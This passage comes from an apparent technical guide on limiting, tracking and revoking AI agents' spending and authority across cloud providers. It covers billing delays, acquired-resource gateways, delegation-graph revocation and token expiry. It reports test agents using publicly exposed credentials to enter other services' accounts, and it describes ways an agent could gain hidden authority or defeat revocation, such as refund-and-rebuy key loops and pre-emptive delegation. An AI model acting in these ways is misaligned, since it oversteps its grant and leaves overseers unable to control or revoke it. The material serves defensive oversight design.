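| Google Cloud | Actual costs usually appear within a day, sometimes later | Up to $4,800, sometimes more |
| Azure | Cost data usually appears within 8–24 hours | $1,600–$4,800 |

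AWS warns of a lag between using a resource and being billed for it, which adds to the delay from its refresh interval. With a 24-hour delay, the hidden amount exceeds A's original grant of $4,000.

Exports can also break down. Harness' *GCP Billing Delay* (2026), an incident report from a firm that processes customers' cloud bills, reproduces a notice from Google about delayed exports. Google said the problem began on 14 January and was fixed on 18 January. In four days without data, A could spend $19,200, almost twice the total the company gave all its agents.

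Setting the alert lower helps only if the delay is short enough. To stop A at $4,000 when the delay is 12 hours, the company would have to set the alert at $1,600, because A can spend another $2,400 before the alert arrives. It would also need someone ready to act immediately. With a 24-hour delay, no threshold works. A ledger that reserves each hour before it begins would block A's sixth hour, whatever the bill shows. The company can use billing data to check the ledger, but the data arrives too late to replace it.

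### Which limits stop an agent

A budget set at a provider may only send a warning. AWS sends alerts by default, and these may arrive after the agent has passed the limit. Customers can attach an action, such as a policy that stops an account from starting new resources, but that policy wouldn't shut down machines the agent had already started.

Google offers both alerts and a limit that stops some kinds of use. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap on one service in one project. The cap is available for the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. When estimated costs exceed the cap, Google pauses new use of that service, including use covered by a commitment that the customer must still pay for. Requests already under way finish, and ongoing charges for resources such as machines and storage continue. Enforcement isn't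 instant, and the customer pays for any excess. IT Brief UK reported on the feature while it was in public preview.

The cap also doesn't fit a budget that covers several services. Suppose A had $1,000 to spend across two of them. Two caps of $1,000 would let A spend $2,000, while two caps of $500 could stop A on one service with money left on the other. A coordinator has the same problem when it splits a budget between agents that can't contact each other.

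A spend cap doesn't replace revocation either. Google lifts it automatically at the start of the next month, so an agent that hit its cap on 20 October can resume on 1 November if it still has its credentials. If an administrator lifts the cap manually, it won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. Moving the project to another billing account removes the cap altogether.

A company using Azure should assume that a budget only sends warnings unless a test shows that it blocks requests. The same test is worth running at any provider, with a small limit and a disposable agent, because a setting called "budget" can either send warnings or block requests.

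### Put the bills into common columns

Adding up bills from several providers is awkward because each names its columns differently. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is a shared billing format maintained by the FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing cloud costs. Its standard columns include provider, account, service, resource, period and cost. Google Cloud lists a FOCUS export among its billing data, and Microsoft has announced support for version 1.0 in Azure's exports.

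The format is particularly useful for commitments because it separates the amount billed from the effective cost, which spreads an advance payment over the use it covers. A's 400 GPU-hours had a billed cost of $1,200 on the day of purchase and have an effective cost of $300 after 100 hours of use. Both figures are correct, but adding them would suggest that A had spent $1,500. The company's ledger counted the whole purchase at once, so the company should match it using billed cost for money and track the remaining hours separately.

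Version 1.2, from May 2025, extended FOCUS to services that charge in credits or tokens, as many AI services do. Version 1.3, from December 2025, added a separate dataset for contract commitments. A provider may still support an older version, so the company should check which columns it receives. FOCUS also can't fix poor labelling. If A is "worker-A" at one provider and "agent_1" at another, the combined bill lists both names without showing that they refer to A.

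FOCUS doesn't record permissions, because it describes charges and holding a permission usually costs nothing. D may be able to read a sensitive database at provider 2 without adding any charge to the bill. A company that watched only its combined bill could wrongly conclude that D had no access to anything.

### Who can see the total

In the example, only the company can see the whole $10,000 grant. Provider 1 sees only A's spending, and provider 2 sees only B's spending and whatever C and D do there. Neither can calculate the total, and provider 2 has no reason to know that D's authority comes from A.

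Identity products alone don't close this gap. Microsoft issues tokens to an agent identity only in the tenant where the company created it. AWS's directory can contain only the agents that someone has put there, although AWS describes it as a single source of truth for all agent identities within an organisation. The company's own ledger also covers only what the company has registered, so it misses an account that an agent opened for itself.

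An outside body could in principle see more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide registry of computing hardware and "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, on anyone who buys compute. The proposal is meant to prevent dangerously large AI training runs, not to help companies manage their agents. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI. The paper acknowledges that the political will and the institutions may not exist yet, and that some of the technical measures aren't ready.

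The case for such checks is that no single provider can recognise a large project spread over many providers, which a buyer can exploit. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible threshold for closer scrutiny of a training run. If a buyer divided a run of that size equally among ten providers, each would see only a tenth of it. To catch this, providers would have to pool their records and recognise the same customer behind different subsidiaries and resellers. Splitting a training run is also technically difficult because the machines need fast connections to one another, but this difficulty doesn't apply to agents doing separate jobs.

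Pooling the records creates a privacy problem, because data on who rents how much compute, and when, can reveal a company's plans to whoever runs the registry or breaks into it. Each provider would also have to pay to verify identities and keep them up to date, which is harder for a small provider than for Amazon.

A lower threshold makes both problems worse. If each of A's GPUs performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, its 400 GPU-hours total about 1.4 × 10²¹ calculations, roughly 7,000 times below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover A would also cover a great many ordinary customers.

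Even a perfect registry would do little to help this company with A. Customer checks identify the company that pays, so they would show A and B as the same customer, and the company already knows that A is its own. The checks would be more useful if an agent opened an account the company didn't know about and had to name the company to get it.

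## Account for resources the agent obtains itself

Agents can already open accounts on their own. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced in April that an agent could create a Cloudflare account, buy a domain and publish an application through a service run by the payments company Stripe. The user logs in to Stripe and accepts Cloudflare's terms. If the user has no Cloudflare account under their email address, Cloudflare creates one and returns a token that the agent can use straight away.

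An agent can gain authority as a by-product of an allowed action. When a company lets its agent buy a domain, the agent also gets an account and a key to it, perhaps without the company noticing. A worker gains authority when it rents a machine whose role has permissions the worker lacks, and an agent gains it by enrolling a free worker that can act for it. The company's ledger has no entry for this authority unless someone adds one.

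### Why the price reveals nothing

In their preprint on acquired resources, Zhu and Wang describe a task in which an agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The agent orders it, pays the correct amount and gets a genuine receipt, but the machine comes with an administrator credential and can act on outside networks. If A placed this order, its available money would fall from $1,000 to $980, and the ledger would balance despite the extra access.

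More careful payment checks would not help. Suppose two machines have the same transaction record, with the same buyer, price, order and receipt, but one is read-only and the other has administrator rights. A check based only on the record must treat both the same way, so it either approves the dangerous machine or rejects the harmless one. Zhu and Wang allow for one exception, where the provider guarantees a limit on what the product can do and the company can judge the order by that limit. Otherwise, someone has to inspect what was delivered.

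Payment checks also miss the four free workers enrolled where the limit is one. Counting workers reveals the excess, but only if whoever is counting knows that the four aliases used to enrol them have the same controller. If each grant had its own count, A and B could each enrol one worker under separate grants, and the company would have two workers while each grant looked compliant. Zhu and Wang therefore count across all grants that share an issuer, an ultimate controller and a version of the policy, so a new grant does not start a new count.

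Stripe's spending limit also doesn't cap an agent's total spending across providers or the number of tokens it holds. According to Cloudflare, the default limit is $100 a month per provider, so an agent that signed up with ten providers could spend $1,000 a month. If it used only their free services, it could hold ten tokens without spending anything.

### Six steps from order to use

Zhu and Wang's solution separates the decision to deliver a resource from the decision to let the agent use it. A gateway receives whatever the provider delivers and withholds it from the agent until a second check.

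| Step | What happens | The $20 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The gateway checks whether the agent may try to obtain this resource | A may order one read-only machine |
| Reserve | The ledger sets aside what the order will use up | $20 leaves A's available money |
| Dispatch | The gateway saves the order and sends it to the provider | Provider 1 receives the order |
| Quarantine | The gateway takes delivery and keeps the resource from the agent | The machine exists, but A can't use it |
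| Resolve | A program reads from the provider what the resource can do | The program finds the administrator credential |
| Activate | The gateway decides whether the agent may use the resource | The gateway refuses |

The first three steps resemble those for any other payment. How the gateway quarantines a resource depends on its type. It can create a machine without starting it, or without a network route. It can keep a key in its own vault. For a new agent, it can withhold the address and credentials that others would need to send it work.

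To resolve a resource, the program reads the resource's current settings at the provider rather than relying on the product description. These settings include its roles, network access, expiry date and whether it can pass authority on. If the program can't read a setting, it assumes the worst case that the provider's guarantees allow. If no guarantee covers that setting, the resource stays in quarantine.

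Activation then depends on two main conditions. In simplified form, a new resource $x$ becomes usable only if

$$\text{powers}(x) \sqsubseteq \text{limit}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Safe}(H \cup \{x\})$$

The first condition requires that $x$ be no more powerful than this type of order permits. The second requires that $x$ and everything already active under the same controller ($H$) together satisfy the company's rules. The $20 machine fails the first condition. A second free worker meets the first condition because each worker is harmless alone, but it fails the second because the combined collection breaks the company's rules.

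Zhu and Wang allow a rule into "Safe" only if removing a resource, or narrowing what it can do, can never break that rule. "At most one worker" qualifies, but "always keep a spare worker running" belongs in a separate check on whether the job can finish. This restriction is useful for revocation because a company can't violate a safety rule by withdrawing a resource.

The gateway repeats its checks at activation in case the provider has changed something since. The agent then receives a handle, a reference that works only through the gateway, and never sees the underlying key. Each protected use needs a new single-use permit. To take the resource back, the company can disable the handle without having to search for copies of the key.

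An order may also time out but still deliver a machine an hour later. The machine goes into quarantine like any other delivery, and A can't use the earlier approval to skip the checks. When one order delivers several resources, the gateway checks each separately. If four workers arrive when the limit is one, the first can become active while the rest stay in quarantine.

### When the money comes back but the key still works

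Suppose A spends $20 on access to a service, receives a key, then cancels and gets a full refund. Its available money is back at $1,000, but A can still use the service if the seller has not disabled the key.

The harm grows if the company allows one active key at a time and the refund also frees that slot. A could then buy a second key with the same $20, get another refund, and repeat this until it held as many keys as it wanted. The ledger would show $1,000 after every round.

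Zhu and Wang record payment, delivery and authority separately, because a resource can be paid for and delivered but refused activation, or refunded but still active. A refund changes only the payment entry. A resource stops counting toward the limit only when reliable evidence shows that nobody can use it any more, or when a permanent block at the receiving end has the same effect. It is not enough for an agent to say it deleted a key, or for the key to disappear from a local list or a screen. If other active resources depend on the key, the system cuts them off before it stops counting the key toward the limit.

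The company therefore needs the "terms of return" in each grant record to specify both what money comes back and what would prove that the authority has ended.

### What AWS and Google already check

Both companies treat starting a machine and giving it an identity as separate permissions, which covers part of the $20 case.

At AWS, a user who sets up a service with a role needs a permission called PassRole as well as permission to use the service. In AWS's example, Alice has no access to the company's file storage, but if she can pass a role that does, the service can work on the files on her behalf. AWS's security blog advises letting users pass only roles that grant no more access than they already have, and AWS generally recommends against a wildcard that covers every role. The company could let A start machines and pass one read-only role, so that A could not attach an administrator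 role.

This control has gaps. For most services, a user passes the role once, during setup, and the service then assumes it whenever it needs to, so withdrawing PassRole from A tomorrow would not remove a role from a machine that A started today. Some AWS services also create their own role and use it by default, so the user doesn't need PassRole. AWS warns that tagging sensitive roles and writing a rule based on the tag to control who can pass them gives unreliable results.

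Google Cloud lets users attach service accounts, which are identities for software, to machines and other resources. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* explains that a user needs one permission to create the resource and another, `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`, to attach the account. The role Google provides for attaching accounts does not let its holder create short-lived tokens for the account directly. But code running on the machine can get credentials for the attached account, so an agent that writes the code can get them indirectly.

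Several Google services used to let users attach a service account without checking that they had permission to impersonate it. In the managed version of Airflow, a tool for scheduling data jobs, users could attach any service account in their project this way. Google Cloud now requires the check, but some organisations still have the old behaviour until they turn it off. The default accounts for App Engine and Compute Engine add to the risk because Google automatically gives them the broad Editor role, which it advises against using in production. An agent that starts a machine and accepts the default account may therefore get far more access than the job needs.

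These two controls check one attachment at a time, inside one provider's cloud. PassRole works only when the role and the service belong to the same AWS account. Neither control counts the free workers that an agent has enrolled elsewhere. Zhu and Wang keep both controls and use each control's decision as evidence for the activation check.

### Test results and what they depend on

Zhu and Wang tested their prototype on 60 cases they constructed themselves. The cases cover paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The prototype accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It stopped 25 of the unsafe cases at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 at the moment of use, for example because the policy had changed after the gateway issued a permit. A second program, which they wrote separately to check the records, gave the same result in every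 case.

Zhu and Wang also ran six narrower checks on the same cases, such as one that sees only the amount and one that sees only the scope of an access token. All six accepted all 60 cases, including the 40 unsafe ones, because Zhu and Wang built every case to satisfy the conditions these checks test. The result illustrates their argument about payment records but doesn't show how often real payment or budget systems fail.

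None of those 60 cases involved a real provider or a working credential. A more realistic test used parts of OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line tools to send requests that could start real containers (isolated software environments) on a local computer. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. A fixed script chose the requests, so the test doesn't show how the gateway would handle a model that tries to bypass it. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the median case took about two milliseconds, though that excludes time spent on networks, disks and the provider's response.

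Getting the necessary data from providers may be harder. Zhu and Wang listed 39 pieces of information that the activation decision needs and checked 32 published items for each one. Seven items came from each of four standards: AP2 for agents' payments, UCP for online shopping, A2A for messages between agents, and MCP for connecting agents to tools. The other four came from RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves. No item supplied all 39 pieces, and the information was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks.

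The method partly explains the size of that number, since a payment receipt isn't expected to describe a machine's network access. But the items were still incomplete when Zhu and Wang pooled all those relevant to one type of resource, which is more telling. A company can't build the activation check from these standards alone. It has to read the provider's own settings and combine them with its record of what is already active.

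All of this depends on complete mediation, which here must cover deliveries and activations as well as payments. The proofs also assume that the program reading the provider's settings misses nothing relevant. Zhu and Wang exclude direct network access, general command-line access and connections to unregistered tool servers. Many useful agents have at least one of these, and could use it to sign up for a service and receive the key directly.

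In Cloudflare's sign-up process, the new token goes to Stripe's command-line tool, which stores it and makes it available to the agent without quarantining it first. Cloudflare also lets any platform with signed-in users take Stripe's place, request the account and receive the token. A company that ran such a platform could keep the token in its own vault, but it would still have to establish what the token allows.

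### Search for what nobody recorded

Without complete mediation, a company has to look for acquired resources afterwards. One way is to search the activity logs for resources created by each identity A has held. It then has to repeat the search for the identities attached to those resources, until it finds nothing new. Suppose A starts a machine with a role, and a program on that machine uses the role to start a second machine. The log may list the role as the creator of the second machine, so a search for A alone would miss it.

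In AWS, PassRole is a permission, so it produces no log entry of its own. AWS tells customers to look instead at the entry for the action that created or changed the resource. For example, when someone creates a function, a small program that AWS runs on demand, the log entry includes the role passed to the function.

The company should also list everything that exists in its accounts and cross off whatever the ledger explains. This can catch resources whose creation nobody traced to an agent. Google Cloud describes this method for Dataform, its tool for managing data transformations. An administrator lists the resources in Cloud Asset Inventory and checks which service account each one uses. Google Cloud also recommends auditing the service accounts, their keys and the policies that control access to them. Keys deserve particular attention because anyone who obtains one can access everything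 the service account can.

A list of direct permissions can also be incomplete. In Google Cloud, one service account can go through a second to obtain a token for a third, even if the first has no direct permission on the third. The company has to follow these chains of accounts to learn what an agent's account can reach.

When the company finds a resource, it needs to record it in the ledger, along with the grant it came from if it can identify that grant. Until then, the company may not know whose work depends on the resource. Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that incomplete task records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

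Both searches cover only accounts the company knows about. Cloudflare links a new account to the user's Stripe email address. If an employee logged in with a personal address, the agent's account would be outside the organisation and missing from its inventories. A charge on a company card might reveal the account, unless it was free. The company could still look for traffic from A's machines to unfamiliar services if it had kept network records where A couldn't alter them. Even if it found the account, it might have no right to close it and would need the employee's help.

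An agent may also use an account that belongs to a stranger. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI found publicly exposed credentials and used them to enter accounts on other services, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a separate OpenAI statement on the incident. Nobody had granted the agents those credentials, so no grant ledger would have listed them. A company can stop its own agent, but the credential stays valid until someone notifies its owner or the service and one of them disables it.

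## Decide which agents a revocation should reach

"Revoke A" is ambiguous because A has passed authority on to C and D. It could mean ending only A's permissions, shutting out everyone A authorised as well, or also forbidding other agents from authorising A again.

### The delegation graph

A delegation graph shows agents as points and delegations as arrows. The example has five arrows: coordinator → A, coordinator → B, A → C, A → D and B → C. The coordinator is the root, where authority starts, and an agent has authority if a path of arrows leads from the root to it. C has two paths, one through A and one through B, while D has one, through A.

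Each permission needs its own graph. If A let C read and write a database while B let C only read it, ending A's authority should leave C able to read but not write. Money needs separate treatment because B's delegation doesn't entitle C to keep $500 that came from A.

If every agent had a single parent, the graph would be a tree, and the company could revoke A by cutting off everything below it. *Bounded Agents* deals with an even simpler case, a single chain. The company could get a tree by running separate copies of C for A and B, but it would have more identities to track.

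### Spread, override and lasting bans

In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices, based on how database systems handled revocation. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, describes these choices, which apply to the example as follows.

| Choice | Options | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it spread? | Local: only the named agent loses authority. Global: so do the agents it authorised | If local, D keeps working. If global, D stops |
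| Does it override other grants? | Weak: other agents' grants stand. Strong: it overrides grants by agents whose authority depends on the revoker | If weak, C keeps B's delegation. If strong, the coordinator can override B |
| Does it leave a ban? | Delete: others may grant the permission again. Negative: a ban blocks new grants until someone lifts it | After a deletion, B could let A back in. A strong ban by the coordinator would stop that |

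The right choice depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and Casini contrast an employee who moves to another job with a user who has abused their rights. It makes sense to keep the permissions the employee gave colleagues and delete those the abuser gave out. Likewise, if A has finished its job and D is still doing useful work, the company may want a local revocation. D's grant then needs a new parent, since A can no longer support it. The 2001 scheme creates a replacement grant for this purpose, and the company should record one in its ledger.

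The classification is more reliable than its original definitions. Suppose the coordinator has authorised both A and C directly, and A is about to authorise C as well. Cramer and Casini show that under a strong, global deletion of A's rights, C loses its access if A authorises it just before the revocation, but keeps it if A does so just after. If A expected to lose its authority, it could therefore make C lose access too by authorising C first.

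Bans are difficult too. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues found in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that the 2001 definition could let in an agent even when every chain leading to it included someone who had banned it. A safe definition closes that gap but makes deciding who has access NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Limiting the length of delegation chains makes the problem manageable. Requiring delegations to form a tree does too, but it rules out shared agents such as C.

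### The rule in VERA

Liu and colleagues propose a rule that amounts to a global, weak revocation with no lasting ban. For a delegation graph $G$ and a withdrawn delegation $e$, the agents to cut off are

$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

where $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents that have a path from the root, and the backslash means "without". In practice, the company lists every agent it can reach from the root, deletes the arrow, makes the list again, and cuts off whoever has disappeared from it. An agent disappears only if every path to it used the deleted arrow.

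Before the revocation, paths lead from the coordinator to A, B, C and D. Without the arrow from the coordinator to A, they lead only to B and C, so the company should cut off A and D. Two simpler methods give different answers.

| Method | Agents cut off | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | A, D | None |
| Cascade down the tree: A and everything below it | A, C, D | C should have stayed |
| Cascade confined to provider 1 | A | D should have gone |

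Removing C is over-revocation because it takes away authority that should have stayed, and B loses a helper it was entitled to use. Leaving D is under-revocation because D keeps working although nobody with valid authority backs it. The cascade confined to provider 1 leaves C in place only because C works at provider 2.

To apply the rule, the company needs a ledger that keeps every delegation, even one that adds nothing to anyone's current access. A list of current permissions is not enough. If B had never authorised C, C could do the same things today, but revoking A would cut it off. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a record of which agents can reach which others through delegation can be insufficient. With $N$ agents below the root, up to $N(N-1)/2$ optional delegations (190 for 20 agents) can be present or absent without changing that record, and each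 can decide the result of a later revocation.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. They gave four openly available models pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. With only a short extract of past events, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the researchers added a trusted decision from outside the model, they got both answers right in 15 or 16 pairs. So the company should use ordinary code to work out which agents to cut off. Liu and colleagues' prototype took only about two milliseconds to do this for 2,000 agents.

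The company also has to decide whether the arrow from A to D stays in the ledger as a live delegation. If it does, D will regain its authority as soon as someone authorises A again, perhaps months later and for a different job. Keeping the delegation live suits a temporary pause, but after a permanent revocation it is safer to mark it as ended, so that D needs a new decision to regain its authority.

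### Calculate simultaneous revocations together

Suppose the company withdraws the coordinator's delegations to both A and B. It might list the agents affected by each withdrawal separately, then combine the two lists.

| Calculation | Agents cut off |
|---|---|
| Withdraw A's delegation alone | A, D |
| Withdraw B's delegation alone | B |
| Combine the two lists | A, B, D |
| Remove both arrows, then calculate | A, B, C, D |

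The combined list misses C. When the company removes A's arrow, C still has its path through B, and when it removes B's arrow from the original graph, C still has its path through A. Only the joint calculation shows that C has lost both. For a set of withdrawn delegations $R$, the correct rule is

$$T(R, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus R)$$

The company can also process the withdrawals one after another, as long as it bases the second calculation on the graph that remains after the first. The mistake arises when two administrators work from the same old copy of the graph, which could easily happen in an emergency.

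To see how often this matters, Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of two to four delegations in random graphs. The delegations in each set all led to the same agent. Combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases, and five in the worst case.

### How often the simpler methods fail

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows they set up in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. The traces included 320 withdrawals after which a shared agent still had another authorisation. In all 320 cases, VERA preserved the agent and a tree cascade removed it.

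Both results follow from the definitions, so those totals show only that the software applied the rule correctly to recorded events. The 20 repeats were also nearly identical, so the 320 cases amount to about 16 different ones.

The results for all 1,960 withdrawals are more informative because they include agents with a single parent. The tree cascade cut off exactly the right agents in 35.7 per cent of withdrawals. A cascade confined to one organisation's systems did so in 49 per cent, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation.

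Liu and colleagues also generated 200 random graphs containing shared agents and used five methods to choose which delegations to withdraw. The tree cascade removed too much for 63.5 to 100 per cent of the chosen delegations, depending on the method, so the error isn't limited to a few carefully chosen examples. These results don't measure how often real companies share agents, which delegations they withdraw, or how much damage an unnecessary interruption does. A company whose agents each have only one parent would see no over-revocation from a tree cascade.

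Real code gives some support. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 had a node with more than one parent. They could test the rule only on the 18 graphs without loops, where the tree cascade was wrong for 54.9 per cent of edges. But these graphs show how a program moves from step to step, and none of them involved an actual revocation.

VERA also lets provider 2 check the result without seeing the whole graph. The proof contains a signed path for every agent that keeps its authority and, for every agent that loses it, a signed list of all the delegations that agent had accepted. This prevents anyone from making C look unsupported by leaving out B's delegation. The prototype rejected all 40 attempted forgeries of this kind. The check assumes that organisations sign truthful lists and that provider 2 has received the latest revocations,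 which VERA does not deliver.

### When one authorisation is not enough

Under VERA's rule, an agent keeps its permission if any one path survives. That suits a shared research assistant that either of two teams may use, but some tasks need more than one approval. If C may release a payment only when both A and B approve, revoking A must also remove that permission from C.

In their preprint on revocation, Zhu and Wang handle such policies by recording the smallest sets of grants that would each be enough. An agent may continue if at least one of these sets contains no withdrawn grants. The table shows what happens to C when A's grant ends. The last policy adds a third approver, E.

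| Policy for C | Sets that are enough | C after A's grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | {A}, {B} | Continues under B |
| Both A and B | {A, B} | Stops |
| Any two of A, B and E | {A, B}, {A, E}, {B, E} | Continues under B and E |

C also can't simply carry on with a job it started under A's authority. Zhu and Wang require the system to decide again whether B's authority covers exactly that job and to record the switch from A's authority to B's. Without this step, C could finish A's work under B's authority. Any helper that C authorised needs its own check unless the same recorded switch covers it. Work that A already queued may still run, whatever the graph shows. Zhu and Wang proved their method under stated assumptions and tested it on 17 scenarios of their own, none involving a real provider.

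### When an agent may be compromised

A delegation graph shows who authorised whom, but harm can also spread through what agents read. Suppose A posts false prices in a shared file and B uses them. B has no delegation from A, so VERA's rule does not revoke B's authority, and B keeps buying at the wrong price. The authorisations that survive a revocation may also be suspect. If A had persuaded B to authorise D before anyone noticed a problem, D would keep its authority.

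In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) therefore keep a second graph of which agents read which outputs. When an alert identifies a bad output, the system traces that output to every agent that used it, directly or through other agents. They compared several responses in 54 test runs with planted faults. A run counted as clean if no action based on bad data reached a protected target, such as a device, after the alert. The last column gives the median share of healthy work at risk that finished without a rerun.

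| Response | Clean runs out of 54 | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the bad output at its source | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future messages | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Quarantine whatever the bad data reached | 54 | 83% |
| Block selected actions and messages | 54 | 100% |

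The first three responses fail because other agents have often read the bad output by the time the alert arrives. Stopping everything downstream works, but it wastes most of the unaffected work.

The difference between quarantine and selective blocking is less certain than it appears from the medians. In 48 matched runs where the fault spread little or moderately, the difference averaged 4.3 percentage points, which could be chance. But when faulty agents kept creating new tasks at the highest rate tested, quarantine preserved 54 per cent of the work, while selective blocking preserved all of it.

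Selective blocking protects only what the company has marked for protection. In a separate smart-home test with a late alert, it stopped every wrong command to a lamp but let an assistant give about 33 answers per run based on bad data, because Zhan and colleagues hadn't marked answers for protection. All these tests used the team's own prototype, which assumes that the alert names the true source, that every message passes through the system, and that the agents don't try to evade it.

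A company can also restrict agents while it investigates. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes that a warning about A should reduce what agents below it may do, even though their credentials are still valid. D might keep its permission to read a database but lose permission to write to it. The system judges each request by the chain of delegations it relies on, so a warning about A needn't affect C's work for B. The system refuses a request if it lacks up-to-date security information about an agent that matters to that request. The paper presents a design but no measurements. Because the design follows delegations, it wouldn't by itself catch B's use of the false prices.

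If someone has stolen A's key, the company should withdraw everything A holds, regardless of who granted it. Liu and colleagues accept that a revocation this broad can be right after a key compromise. The thief may also have authorised agents that never appeared in the ledger, so the company can't rely on the graph alone.

### When removing too much is the better error

The choice depends on what each error would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent is unsafe, $H$ the harm if the company wrongly leaves it running, and $L$ the loss if the company wrongly stops it. Stopping the agent has the lower expected cost when

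$$p > \frac{L}{L + H}$$

Suppose stopping C for an hour would delay $200 worth of work, while a compromised C could do $10,000 of damage in that time. The company should then stop C if it thinks the chance of compromise, $p$, is above about 2 per cent. The company won't know $p$ exactly, but a rough guess is enough when the costs are this far apart.

Over-revocation is most attractive when the harm would be permanent and the interruption brief. The company can restore C's access within minutes, but it can't take back a customer list that C has sent to a stranger. Over-revocation is less attractive when many teams depend on the agent, or when stopping it would cause damage. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data unusable, and stopping one that monitors the others may hide the problem the company is trying to find.

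A mistaken suspension does little harm if it is temporary and the company keeps the delegations in its ledger so that it can restore them. If A has finished its job, the company should cut off A and D and let C continue for B. If it suspects that A is compromised, it should also suspend C until someone has checked what C read from A. If B used A's output, the company should suspend B until someone has checked that output too.

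## Withdraw credentials and permissions at each provider

Suppose A has finished its job, so the company has decided to cut off A and D and let C continue for B. Besides marking the two grants as ended in the company's ledger, somebody has to withdraw A's credentials at provider 1 and D's at provider 2.

### The order of work

1. **Block new grants and renewals.** The company stops other agents from delegating to A or D, and stops the providers from issuing them new tokens or sessions.
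2. **Deny existing sessions.** Each provider starts refusing sessions that are already open.
3. **Remove roles and keys.** The company takes away the permissions behind those sessions and disables any long-lived keys.
4. **Remove the identity.** The company deletes the agent's account or directory entry once nothing depends on it.

If the company denied A's existing sessions before blocking new ones, A could open another. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a policy denying every session of a role that began before a cut-off. The cut-off is about 30 seconds in the future to allow time for the policy to spread. A session that A opens a minute later works normally unless the company has already changed the trust policy that lets A take on the role.

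The identity goes last because the company needs it to find what the agent created.

The company should script these steps in advance, because an agent can take many actions while someone looks for the right menu. AWS's *Revoke user access*, a procedure for people's accounts, advises customers to automate the work and assumes that they set up the deny policy before the emergency. For an agent that works under an employee's account, the company can follow AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions*, which suggests removing all the user's access, ending their AWS portal session and disabling their sign-in.

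### Keep cleanup access separate

Suppose A's role is the only one that can stop the machines A started. If the company deletes that role at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the machines run for another 63 hours. At $200 an hour, that costs $12,600, more than the company granted to all its agents combined.

The same thing can happen without a deletion. AWS's session policy denies every action to everyone with an open session under the role, including any program the company uses to shut machines down. That program would need a new session, but the company has just blocked new sessions.

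The company therefore needs a separate cleanup role that A can't assume. The role should be able to list and stop machines but not start them. Ending a role's sessions at AWS also requires the PutRolePolicy permission, which lets its holder attach policies to the role. Those policies could also add permissions, so the company should not give its agents PutRolePolicy. The company should test the cleanup role on a disposable machine before relying on it.

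### How a provider checks a token

A reference token points to a record that the issuer keeps. The service that receives the token has to check with the issuer what the token allows, a step called introspection. Once the issuer deletes the record, the next check fails.

A self-contained token lists its permissions and expiry time and is digitally signed by the issuer. The service receiving the token checks the signature without contacting the issuer, so it keeps accepting the token until it expires, even if the issuer has since disabled the agent's account. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, issues tokens of this type. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the security firm ERNW's blog, Microsoft believes contacting the issuer on every call would use too many resources.

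Temporary AWS credentials have a fixed expiry. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS also evaluates a credential's permissions each time someone uses it. A credential with 11 hours left becomes useless once a policy denies it everything, so its remaining lifetime is a poor guide to how long an agent can keep working.

RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, lets an app send the issuer a request to revoke a token. The request goes only to the issuer, so if the token is self-contained, the service that accepts it isn't notified. The standard also relies on the app to make the request, which works for an agent that returns its token after finishing a job, but not for one that has gone wrong. Entra doesn't support the standard. A provider that does is supposed to list a `revocation_endpoint` in its published settings, so the company can check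 for support beforehand.

Services could instead consult a shared list of revoked tokens. Insinuator mentions one proposal for such a list that expired without becoming a standard. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) points to a newer proposal, the Token Status List, which was still a draft in February 2026.

### What an agent can do before its token expires

Suppose D holds a self-contained token that is valid for 15 more minutes, and makes 10 calls a second. After the company revokes its authority, D can still make

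$$10 \times 60 \times 15 = 9{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

If each call costs ten cents, D's 9,000 calls would cost $900, which someone else would have to pay because D has no budget of its own. If each call reads one customer record, D can copy 9,000 records. If D has passed the token to three helpers that work at the same speed, the four of them can make 36,000 calls.

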